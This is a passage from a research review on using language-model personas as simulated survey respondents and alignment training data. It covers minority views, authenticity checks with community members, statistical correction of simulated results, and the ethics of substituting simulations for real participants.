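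In another image experiment, Falahati and colleagues used three reward models that predicted people's taste in pictures. When they left one out, variation in the quality it measured fell about as much as when they used a single reward model for all the choices, so including two groups evidently does not help preserve variation for a third.

The tests on language models used only even splits. After 20 rounds of retraining on preferences for shorter and longer texts, a small GPT-2 model still produced a range of lengths. Qwen2.5 1.5B was retrained for 30 rounds with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety, and its wording stayed more varied than with either reward alone. Neither experiment involved personas or opposing moral views, and most people want a model to be both helpful and safe.

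### Leaving the model untrained

A developer who mainly needs accurate proportions could keep the variety in the prompts. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generate a large pool of personas, have an untrained model answer survey questions as each of them, and then choose weights so that

population's answers ≈ the sum, over all personas, of (weight × that persona's answers)

The personas' weights are fitted to real survey results and tested on other questions from the same survey. The personas don't need to resemble anyone in the population. If 5% of them voice a view that 15% of people hold, the weights can triple the influence of those personas. But weighting, like resampling, can't restore a view that no persona voices.

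Across 14 Pew surveys, the average squared error on the held-out questions was 0.014. If that is an average over answer options, the typical error is about 12 percentage points, large enough to miss a view held by one person in ten. The method produces survey totals, so an assistant replying to one user would also need a rule for choosing which persona to use.

### Minority moral views within one country

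None of these studies tests whether a model trained on persona-based data preserves minority moral views within a country. Agarwal and colleagues tested national averages, Zhang and colleagues tested one value at a time, and Falahati and colleagues tested preferences about images, length, helpfulness and safety. None of the studies trained one general model on many kinds of simulated people and then checked it for all of those people's views. Agarwal and colleagues say they take no position on whether a developer should build one model that adapts to each country or a separate one for each.

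The closest evidence is mixed. It comes from single models trained on real people's answers, with a description of each person in the prompt. Ziaei's model became more accurate but less varied, while Park and colleagues' model became more accurate and less distorted. Both were trained on real answers, so neither shows what happens when a language model also writes the answers.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. The Integrated Values Survey typically has at least 1,200 respondents per country, so about 120 of them would hold a view shared by a tenth of the public. That is enough to train on some and set others aside. A developer could generate data from one country's respondents and use it to train four copies of a model, one for each combination of training method (SFT or DPO) and prompt (with or without the persona). Each copy would then answer questions not used in training.

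The copies trained without personas should answer each question many times at an ordinary temperature, so that the researchers can compare how often the minority view appears with its share in the survey. With 100 answers per question, a true share of 10% would usually be measured as between 4% and 16%, so the comparison would need dozens of questions. The copies trained with personas should answer in the role of the people who were set aside, and the researchers should report separate results for those who disagree with their own group. The researchers could then repeat the process, with each copy writing the next round's data, to test whether fixed quotas of personas stop the losses from compounding.

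## Checking synthetic personas with the communities they depict

Simulated answers can pass every format check and still sound wrong to the people they represent. A developer could find this out by showing the answers to members of the community, but the result depends on what the developer asks them. Suppose a model, playing the Mennonite mechanic, has answered the question about an ageing mother. Someone who has never met a Mennonite could guess whether the mechanic would like the answer, but a Mennonite could say whether it is typical of their church, or whether they or people they know would give the same answer for the same reasons.

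The best test of a synthetic persona's authenticity is to ask members of the community it depicts whether they would say what it says, but researchers have mostly asked easier questions. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) came closer in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, where experienced interviewers compared simulated participants with real people they had interviewed.

| Question | Study | Who answered | Main weakness |
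|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer would this persona prefer? | Castricato and colleagues | 80 people imitating assigned personas | People and models may share a stereotype |
| Which answer is more typical of your country? | Agarwal and colleagues | 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan | The majority's answer wins |
| How does this compare with what real participants told you? | Kapania and colleagues | 19 researchers | They knew a model had written the answers |

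### Imitating a persona

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people online and assigned four to each of 20 personas. For ten questions, participants picked the answer their persona would prefer, with instructions to choose "not based on your personal preferences". The researchers then compared the majority choice of three of the four people with the choices of GPT-4 and other models.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that happen by chance:

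kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

GPT-4's kappa with people was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.7 means they agreed on 85% of questions. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4 or other models agreed with people most.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 interprets a profile much as people do. But it is little help in judging authenticity, because the raters didn't have to belong to the groups they imitated and may share GPT-4's stereotypes.

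Majority votes also hide disagreement. An answer that 30% of possible raters prefer will win a majority vote among three randomly chosen raters only 22% of the time, and one that 10% prefer will win about 3% of the time. A developer who filters training data by such votes could therefore remove the views the personas were meant to protect.

Some researchers have a model evaluate the personas. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025), a review of 81 articles, found cases in which the same model had also written them.

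### Judging what is typical

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, raters judged advice from models trained on persona-based data for the raters' own countries. They did not judge the personas themselves. For each of ten dilemmas, a rater read two responses in random order, one from the model trained for their country and one from a comparison model, and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in that country.

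Raters chose the model trained on simulated data over the original Llama model an estimated 66% of the time. The rate was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. A second group compared the same model with one trained on Community Alignment, the dataset of real people's choices. Indian raters preferred the model trained on simulated data 62% of the time, while Brazilian raters were almost evenly split, at 52%.

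The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which an automatic judge's scores for the two models differed most. This made differences in values easier to see without favouring either model, but the preferences would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

Asking raters which answer is more typical is a reasonable test of whether a model reflects a country's general outlook, but it penalizes minority views. Suppose 90 of 100 raters think that caring for a parent at home depends on the circumstances, and ten think it is always a duty. All 100 may correctly say that the first view is more typical, so a faithful simulation of the ten would lose every comparison. If raters instead chose the answer closer to their own view, the simulation would win ten of the 100 comparisons.

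Agarwal and colleagues asked raters which response better matched their own values, mainly to help the raters separate their own views from their country's. They don't report the answers because the samples were too small to support conclusions about whole countries. One Japanese rater said that society there values harmony, but added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity". Comparing the two sets of answers could have shown whether raters like this one found their own values in the responses that others called typical.

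The researchers preferred to ask about typicality because they couldn't recruit representative raters. Of the 68 Indians who took part, 53 were men and only five were 40 or older. A young man can report what most Indians think even if he disagrees, but his impression of older women may be wrong. Raters may also reward familiar details. One praised a suggestion to organise a family reunion through a WhatsApp group as "quintessentially Indian", which may be true but reveals little about values.

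### What interviewers and group members noticed

Kapania and colleagues asked 19 researchers to each bring a transcript from a recent interview study. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of a similar participant, interviewed the model for 30 to 45 minutes and compared its answers with the transcript. Many were surprised at first by how well the answers matched. One who had studied older people recognised their complaints about having no control over daily routines in care homes.

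Problems appeared as the interviews went on. A researcher who studied software that manages employees found that a simulated worker listed benefits that managers hear about but workers don't necessarily experience. The answer mixed the managers' side of a conflict with the workers' side. A survey question about whether the worker supported the software might not have revealed this.

Another researcher asked a model about a student who had been admitted to an elite university. When she described the student as a Latina from a low-income family, the answer focused on what the student's community lacked and left out its strengths. When she gave no background, the answer described a student with family support, plenty of resources and an early start on preparing. Each answer seemed plausible alone, and the stereotype became clear only when she compared them.

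The simulated participants also accepted the interviewer's assumptions too readily. A researcher who thought that driving apps told drivers too little had met real drivers who said they got all the information they needed, but the model tended to accept the assumption behind her questions. This is a serious fault when trying to preserve unusual views, because some people mainly disagree with the question itself.

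Real participants also revealed things slowly. Occupational therapists first gave the recommended answer, that people with dementia should join in activities with everyone else. They admitted only on the fourth day that they often had to separate people with dementia from the others. Asking each persona a question only once, as in PERSONA, may yield only the recommended answer.

These observations help identify faults but can't show how common they are. The researchers were sceptical from the start, knew they were talking to a model, and used only one model, which is now old. Their instructions also asked for detailed answers, which may explain some of the long-windedness they disliked. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) reports more favourable results. When an AI interviewer kept repeating itself, simulated participants expressed frustration much as people did, and one refused to answer again.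 Simulated participants are therefore useful for testing interviewers, although objecting to repetition is easier than rejecting a false assumption.

Members of a group can also dislike an imitation of their own way of speaking. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which speakers of African American English preferred a model that used standard American English. Some of them, and some queer participants, called models that imitated their speech "a mockery". Those models might have scored highly on a measure of shared vocabulary.

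People who know a group well sometimes judge personas in its place. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), ten people with at least a year of caregiving experience looked for stereotypes in simulated people with Down syndrome. Carers may notice mistakes that strangers would miss, but they may also share assumptions that people with Down syndrome would reject.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

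Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that reproducing some earlier results doesn't justify using a simulation in place of people in a new study, and neither does producing answers that readers can't tell from real ones. Researchers often defend simulations with one of these two results.

Replacing human respondents with simulated ones requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the model did not see the test questions during training. If it had, its accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on new questions. The second is that its errors do not change the quantity being studied. Suppose a simulation overstates religious people's support for a policy by 10 points and understates secular people's support by 10. If the two groups are the same size, the average across them is right, but the gap between them is wrong by 20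 points.

High accuracy doesn't remove this danger. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate biased by about 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A developer can avoid these assumptions by collecting some real answers and using them to correct the simulated result. Suppose 70% of a large set of personas say that adult children must take in their parents. The developer then asks 100 randomly chosen community members, and 55% agree, while 67% of the personas built for those same people agree.

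corrected share = share in the large set + (real people's share − their personas' share)

The result is 70 + (55 − 67) = 58%. A refinement called prediction-powered inference adjusts how much the simulated answers count, so that useless predictions have little effect. With large enough samples, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the real answers alone. The real sample has to represent the same population as the personas, or the developer has to be able to weight it correctly.

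So far, adding simulated answers has only slightly reduced the number of human answers needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the same precision as at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Tests on two social surveys found gains of up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher with enough real answers to estimate the correction reliably may not need the simulation.

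A statistical correction solves only part of the problem for training data. A developer can use it to work out that 58% of the examples should express a view, but not which personas have the wrong stance or which paragraphs give reasons that no member of the community would give. The developer would still need real answers from dissenters.

### A protocol for testing authenticity

A sound test would compare simulated answers with both real members' answers and outsiders' imitations. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected all three and found that the models often resembled the outsiders, but they relied on measures of similarity. Members of the community could judge the answers themselves:

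1. Members answer a set of questions in their own words and give their reasons. The developer makes sure to include people who disagree with the group's usual positions.
2. Outsiders answer the same questions while imitating members.
3. The developer builds a persona for each member who took part and has the model answer as that persona.
4. Other members read pairs of answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They choose the one that they or people they know would be more likely to give.
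5. For each answer, they say separately whether they recognise the stance and the reasons, and explain what seems wrong.

The answers in a pair should take the same stance where possible. Otherwise, raters may choose the side they agree with. For example, if a Mennonite rater compares two refusals to repair army trucks, one based on church teaching and the other on civilian deaths, the rater has to consider the reasons.

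The pairs should cover every combination of sources. If members choose real answers over simulated ones 60% of the time, the personas' answers are recognisably worse than real people's. If members also show no preference between the personas' answers and the outsiders', the model's answers may be little better than an outsider's guess.

Raters can't tell from a pair of answers whether a view is missing from the whole dataset, so the developer also has to compare the full range of real and simulated answers. *Justice After Identity* (2026) recommends comparing confidence, reasons and variation within groups, as well as how answers change when the person has something at stake or when identities are reversed.

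The number of judgments needed depends on how small a preference the developer wants to detect. For a preference of 60% against an even split, with an 80% chance of detecting it and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the calculation is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² = about 194

Each pairing needs its own 194 judgments. Detecting a weaker preference of 55% would take about 780, so finding no difference with 194 doesn't prove that the personas are authentic.

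The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. To allow for this, the developer multiplies the total by

1 + (judgments per person − 1) × correlation between one person's judgments

If each person gives ten judgments and the correlation between one person's judgments is 0.1, the developer needs about 369 judgments from 37 people. If the correlation is 0.3, the developer needs about 718 judgments from 72 people. Judgments of the same question are also correlated, so the developer needs many questions as well as many raters.

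In Brazil, where the result was uncertain, forty people made about 400 judgments comparing the trained model with the original. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgments by the same person, these are equivalent to about 210 independent judgments, but reliably detecting a preference of 58% takes about 305. Brazilians may therefore have slightly preferred the trained model, and the sample may well have been too small to show it.

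### Pay, burden and disagreement

Paying raters need not be expensive. Agarwal and colleagues paid $8 an hour, while Kapania and colleagues gave each researcher $45 for a session of up to 90 minutes, or at least $30 an hour. At $30 an hour, hiring 37 people for one hour would cost $1,110. But if 30% of the community are dissenters, a developer would have to recruit about 120 members at random to find 37 dissenters. A small community may not have that many willing people, especially if several companies ask.

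Checking personas can also be unpleasant. One researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study felt unsettled when the model claimed experiences like her own, and called it "creepy and disingenuous". Raters may have to read dozens of such answers about discrimination, illness or faith. Organizers should tell them this in advance, let them skip questions, and pay them in full even if they stop.

Community members will also disagree about what counts as a caricature. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had used AI companions and let them talk to a chatbot with a chosen race and gender. The participants disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypical. Some rejected open references to race but still expected the chatbot's answers to reflect a distinct culture.

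Averaging raters' judgments of authenticity would favour whichever part of the community supplied the most raters. Asking only the community's leaders could be worse, since a church elder may dismiss a persona who supports divorce as inauthentic even though some members hold that view. The developer should therefore record each rater's own position and report the judgments separately for each position. An answer that reformers recognise and traditionalists don't may still be authentic, but only for a reformer's persona.

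## Simulated people and real participation in AI development

Community members who check simulated answers can make them more accurate, but they don't necessarily gain any say over the model that a developer trains on those answers. Some researchers therefore object to replacing people with simulations even where the simulations work well. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) make this objection most fully in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*.

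### The case against replacing participants

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals to use language models in place of human participants. Thirteen were papers, including "Out of One, Many", and three were commercial products. Ten were in favour of the idea, five were mixed and one was critical. The review left out work that discussed the idea without testing or pursuing it, so these numbers are weak evidence of what researchers in general think. The most common motive was speed, which 14 proposals mentioned. Eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting people from harm.

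Agnew and colleagues first raise four practical problems with substituting language models for human participants. Models invent facts, keep the attitudes of the period when they were trained, represent minority opinions poorly, and can't supply measurements such as reaction times. They accept that better models may solve all four. They mainly argue that substitution also conflicts with three values, and that better models wouldn't remove this conflict.

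Representing people means acting for them and responding to them as their views and needs change. The people whose writing trained a model have no way to correct it when it misrepresents them.

Inclusion means sharing power, an idea that Agnew and colleagues take from Sherry Arnstein. She argued in a classic essay on public planning that real participation redistributes power to people who lack it. Even someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers can withhold information, quit, complain or go to a journalist, none of which a simulated rater can do.

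**Understanding** concerns how researchers interpret answers. If someone comparing two website designs clicks "2" on a seven-point scale, a researcher takes the click as a preference because that is what the researcher would mean by it. If an alien clicked "2" by bumping the mouse, the researcher would have no reason to infer a preference. Agnew and colleagues think language models may have a little common ground with researchers because they learn from human text, but much less than people do. This gap matters more to psychologists than to developers, who may only need realistic text.

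### What would remain if simulations were perfect

If a developer could simulate the Mennonite mechanic perfectly, so that the persona always gave the answer and reasons the real man would give that day, some objections would no longer apply.

One of these is that simulated people don't bring up new issues. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier, and also used GPT-4o to play each of them. The people and their personas received the same instructions, such as to discuss something controversial. The personas tended to choose familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or events that happened after GPT-4o's training. This is a serious fault in a current method, although GPT-4o is an old model. But a perfect simulation would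 raise whatever the mechanic would raise, if the developer let it choose the subject.

The objection that simulated people can't change their minds would partly disappear, but the developer would have to keep updating the persona, which requires staying in touch with the mechanic. How often it needs updating depends on the subject. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own statements from two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences, though nearly half edited them, mostly in small ways. Opinions about a war or a scandal could change much faster.

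Consent would still matter, and it would matter more as simulations became more accurate. Survey participants can decline to state their religion, but an accurate simulation could reveal it. Correctly predicting that the mechanic would agree to take part also isn't the same as getting his agreement, just as knowing that a friend would lend you their car doesn't entitle you to take it.

The objection about accountability would also remain. A poll that predicted every election perfectly wouldn't make elections unnecessary, because voters also use them to remove governments. Similarly, if a persona wrote a convincing complaint about how a developer treats Mennonites, the developer could delete it without consequence, whereas a real participant could take the same complaint to a regulator.

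However, this objection is weaker when real participants have little power, as is often the case. A company that pays people to rate answers and then ignores their complaints is hardly more accountable than one that uses personas.

### Speaking for other people

A developer that trains a model on simulated Mennonites in effect tells the model's users what Mennonites think. A group usually accepts spokespeople because it chose them or can replace them, but Mennonites did not choose the developer and cannot replace it. Agnew and colleagues cite the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who defined representation as acting in people's interest and in a way that responds to them.

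If simulated personas answered exactly as a community's members would, the developer would not misrepresent their views, but would still decide what to ask and how to use the answers. If all the questions are about war and divorce, the model won't learn how members settle disputes with one another, which they may consider more important.

Historians, journalists and pollsters describe groups without asking permission, and a developer who refused to do so might leave small communities out of the data altogether. Describing a group without its permission is a more serious problem when the description is mistaken for the group's own words. In March 2026, an Axios article cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the finding came from simulated people created by the start-up Aaru, and that the article didn't initially disclose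 this. The finding may well have been correct, but readers would have assumed that someone had asked real people. Developers could avoid a similar mistake by stating how many of the training examples expressing a group's views came from its members and how many came from a model.

Consent is harder to apply to invented personas, because there is no individual for a developer to ask. An alternative is to give the community that a persona represents some control. First Nations in Canada, for example, assert collective rights over data about their communities through the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession). But collective control can silence dissenters, so any such arrangement would need to let them contribute without their leaders' approval.

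### What PRISM gathered and whom it missed

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows what a serious attempt at real participation can achieve. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, described in their own words their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Most then talked with some of 21 language models about anything they liked, something important to them or something controversial in their community. They rated the models' replies and explained what was good or bad about each conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

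The researchers used the ratings to test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited other people. Models picked by 100 white people tended to suit the whole sample better than models picked by 100 representative people, but they suited non-white people less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have chosen the all-white groups. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was an option.

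PRISM also left out many people. About 65% of participants were white and 2.1% were Muslim, although Muslims make up about a quarter of the world's population. Nine participants were born in India and 19 in Nigeria, but none lived in either country. Of the 50 from the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Participants had to speak English, be registered on a website for paid online studies and use a computer, since the task didn't work on phones.

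Participants also gained little power. They had 14 days to withdraw their data, and the researchers offered to remove entries from the public dataset after that. But removal wouldn't affect models that other developers had already trained on the data. Kirk and colleagues call the participation "thin" because they couldn't give participants the power to change how companies' models behave, and because participants don't share in the profits.

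PRISM's participants also contributed to simulations of other people, because PERSONA took its questions from their conversations. PRISM's terms allow developers to use the data this way, and the consent form said the data would become public for future research, but few participants can have expected this use.

### How real raters change a model

Which real people rate a model's answers can also change how it behaves after training. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender. They trained seven small and medium-sized models on ratings from different groups and used GPT-4o mini to score the results.

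| Ratings used for training | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness 5.0 points higher |
| White people instead of Black people | Emotional awareness 4.7 points higher |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity 3.4 points lower |

These differences don't show that one group gives better ratings, because GPT-4o mini's scores for toxicity and emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' ideas of those qualities than to others'. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' scores also reflect a point of view.

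How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 when they kept only the majority's rating and 3.9 when they kept only unanimous ones. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity removed most of the data, which may explain much of the 3.9-point result. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all (22.9 points), which suggests the minority's ratings contained useful information.

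Ali and colleagues conclude that including more people's judgments can make models safer. Their evidence supports this for toxicity as measured by GPT-4o mini. They didn't test whether the models could express the minority's views.

Real ratings also reflect habits that have little to do with values. In *PRISM-X*, participants compared an ordinary Llama model with versions trained on the PRISM ratings and versions given only a description of the participant. They chose the ordinary model's first reply 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on everyone's ratings, 31.8% for one trained to adapt to each person's ratings, and 17.7% for those given only a description. This is some evidence that people's choices contain information that descriptions lack. However, the trained models also wrote longer and more flattering replies, which participants favored, and short replies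 explain much of the low score for the versions given descriptions.

### The case for simulated participants

The best argument for simulation is that PRISM has gaps, so a developer may have to choose between a simulated Nigerian farmer and no Nigerian farmer at all. Data from real people is also not necessarily representative, and earlier datasets were much narrower than PRISM. According to Kirk and colleagues, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback in one early and influential dataset.

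Cost is a weaker reason to use simulated people for small datasets than for large ones. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work, so paying all 1,500 people would have cost about £16,000 before recruitment fees. A large AI company could easily afford that. The savings matter more for a dataset the size of PERSONA, which contains 317,200 preference pairs. According to one proposal reviewed by Agnew and colleagues, labels from a model cost about a thirtieth as much as labels from crowd workers.

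Simulation can also spare people unpleasant work. Examples in the proposals include trying to make a model produce harmful material and testing what to say to someone who is suicidal. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that simulation's practical faults don't refute this argument. They add that people may want to hand over such work, and that researchers should ask them.

These are good reasons to use some simulation, but it isn't a reliable substitute for the people who are hardest to recruit, whom models often simulate worst. A developer that can report that 200 of its personas are Nigerian may feel less pressure to recruit any Nigerians. The Indian and Brazilian participants in Community Alignment show that recruitment can reach further than PRISM did.

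### Companies that sell simulated respondents

Businesses already pay for simulated opinions. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that investors valued the start-up Simile at $2 billion in July 2026. Its chief executive, Joon Park, led the interview study of 1,052 Americans described earlier. According to Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Simile, like that study, builds its simulations from interviews with real people. Its clients include the pharmacy chain CVS Health, and it works with the polling company Gallup to simulate how the public would answer policy questions.

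Simulation may work well enough for routine market research. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs that compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human responses to ideas for personal-care products. The simulation reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys. However, the study measured what people said they would buy and didn't check what they bought. A company can also catch a wrong prediction by testing a product on real customers before selling it widely, but people may never find out that a model has misstated their values.

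Political uses are riskier. According to Key, one company is building simulated voters to advise canvassers, street by street, in a British mayoral election. A pollster she interviewed doubted that the method would work for anything new, such as party leaders campaigning in chicken costumes. Campaigns that rely on simulated voters might also stop asking residents what they want to discuss.

Other companies automate the interviewer instead of the interviewee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The absence of human can sometimes be a feature, not a bug*, describes Outset, a company valued at $800 million that uses AI to interview real people. This makes interviews cheaper, and the people interviewed can still raise their own concerns or refuse to continue, as some do when they find that the interviewer is a chatbot.

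### Dividing the work

Developers can combine simulated and real participants in several ways.

| Arrangement | What members of the group control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personas test the questions, and people supply the training data | Every answer in the data | Costs the most and misses people who are hard to recruit |
| An AI interviewer questions people | Their own answers | The developer usually chooses the questions |
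| Members choose the questions, and personas answer them | The subjects covered | Answers may be caricatures |
| People give interviews, and personas based on them answer further questions | Whether their persona exists and, if they can review it, what it says | People have to keep checking |

Testing questions or comparing models is the safest use of personas. In *PRISM-X*, the personas' overall ranking of four models correlated with people's at 0.98 to 0.99. But the personas picked each person's favourite model only 32% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A developer could therefore use personas to drop an unpopular model early, but shouldn't rely on them to determine what a particular person wants.

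Interview-based personas are more promising for training data because they can be used to generate a lot of text while leaving people some control. Participants in *PRISM-X* also seem to prefer this kind of openness. On average, they rated the acceptability of personalising an assistant from what people deliberately tell it at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for inferring preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

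Agnew and colleagues suggest that participants should help set the agenda and then supervise the simulations that stand in for them. Suppose 40 members of a community help choose 500 questions and give interviews, and a model answers every question as each of them. That produces 20,000 answers, far too many for the members to read, but each member could check 25 randomly chosen answers from their own persona. If 10% of a persona's answers are wrong, the member has a 93% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 22%, so the check would usually catch a simulation that is often wrong but could easily miss a rare, serious error. Members should therefore also be able to search the answers for the subjects they care about most.

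This counts as more than quality control only if members can reject their persona and have the developer delete all its answers. The developer has to offer that option before training begins, because deleting an answer from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Later versions would need new consent and checks. Only 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants took part in the follow-up two years later, so a developer should expect to lose touch with many people and decide in advance when to retire their personas.
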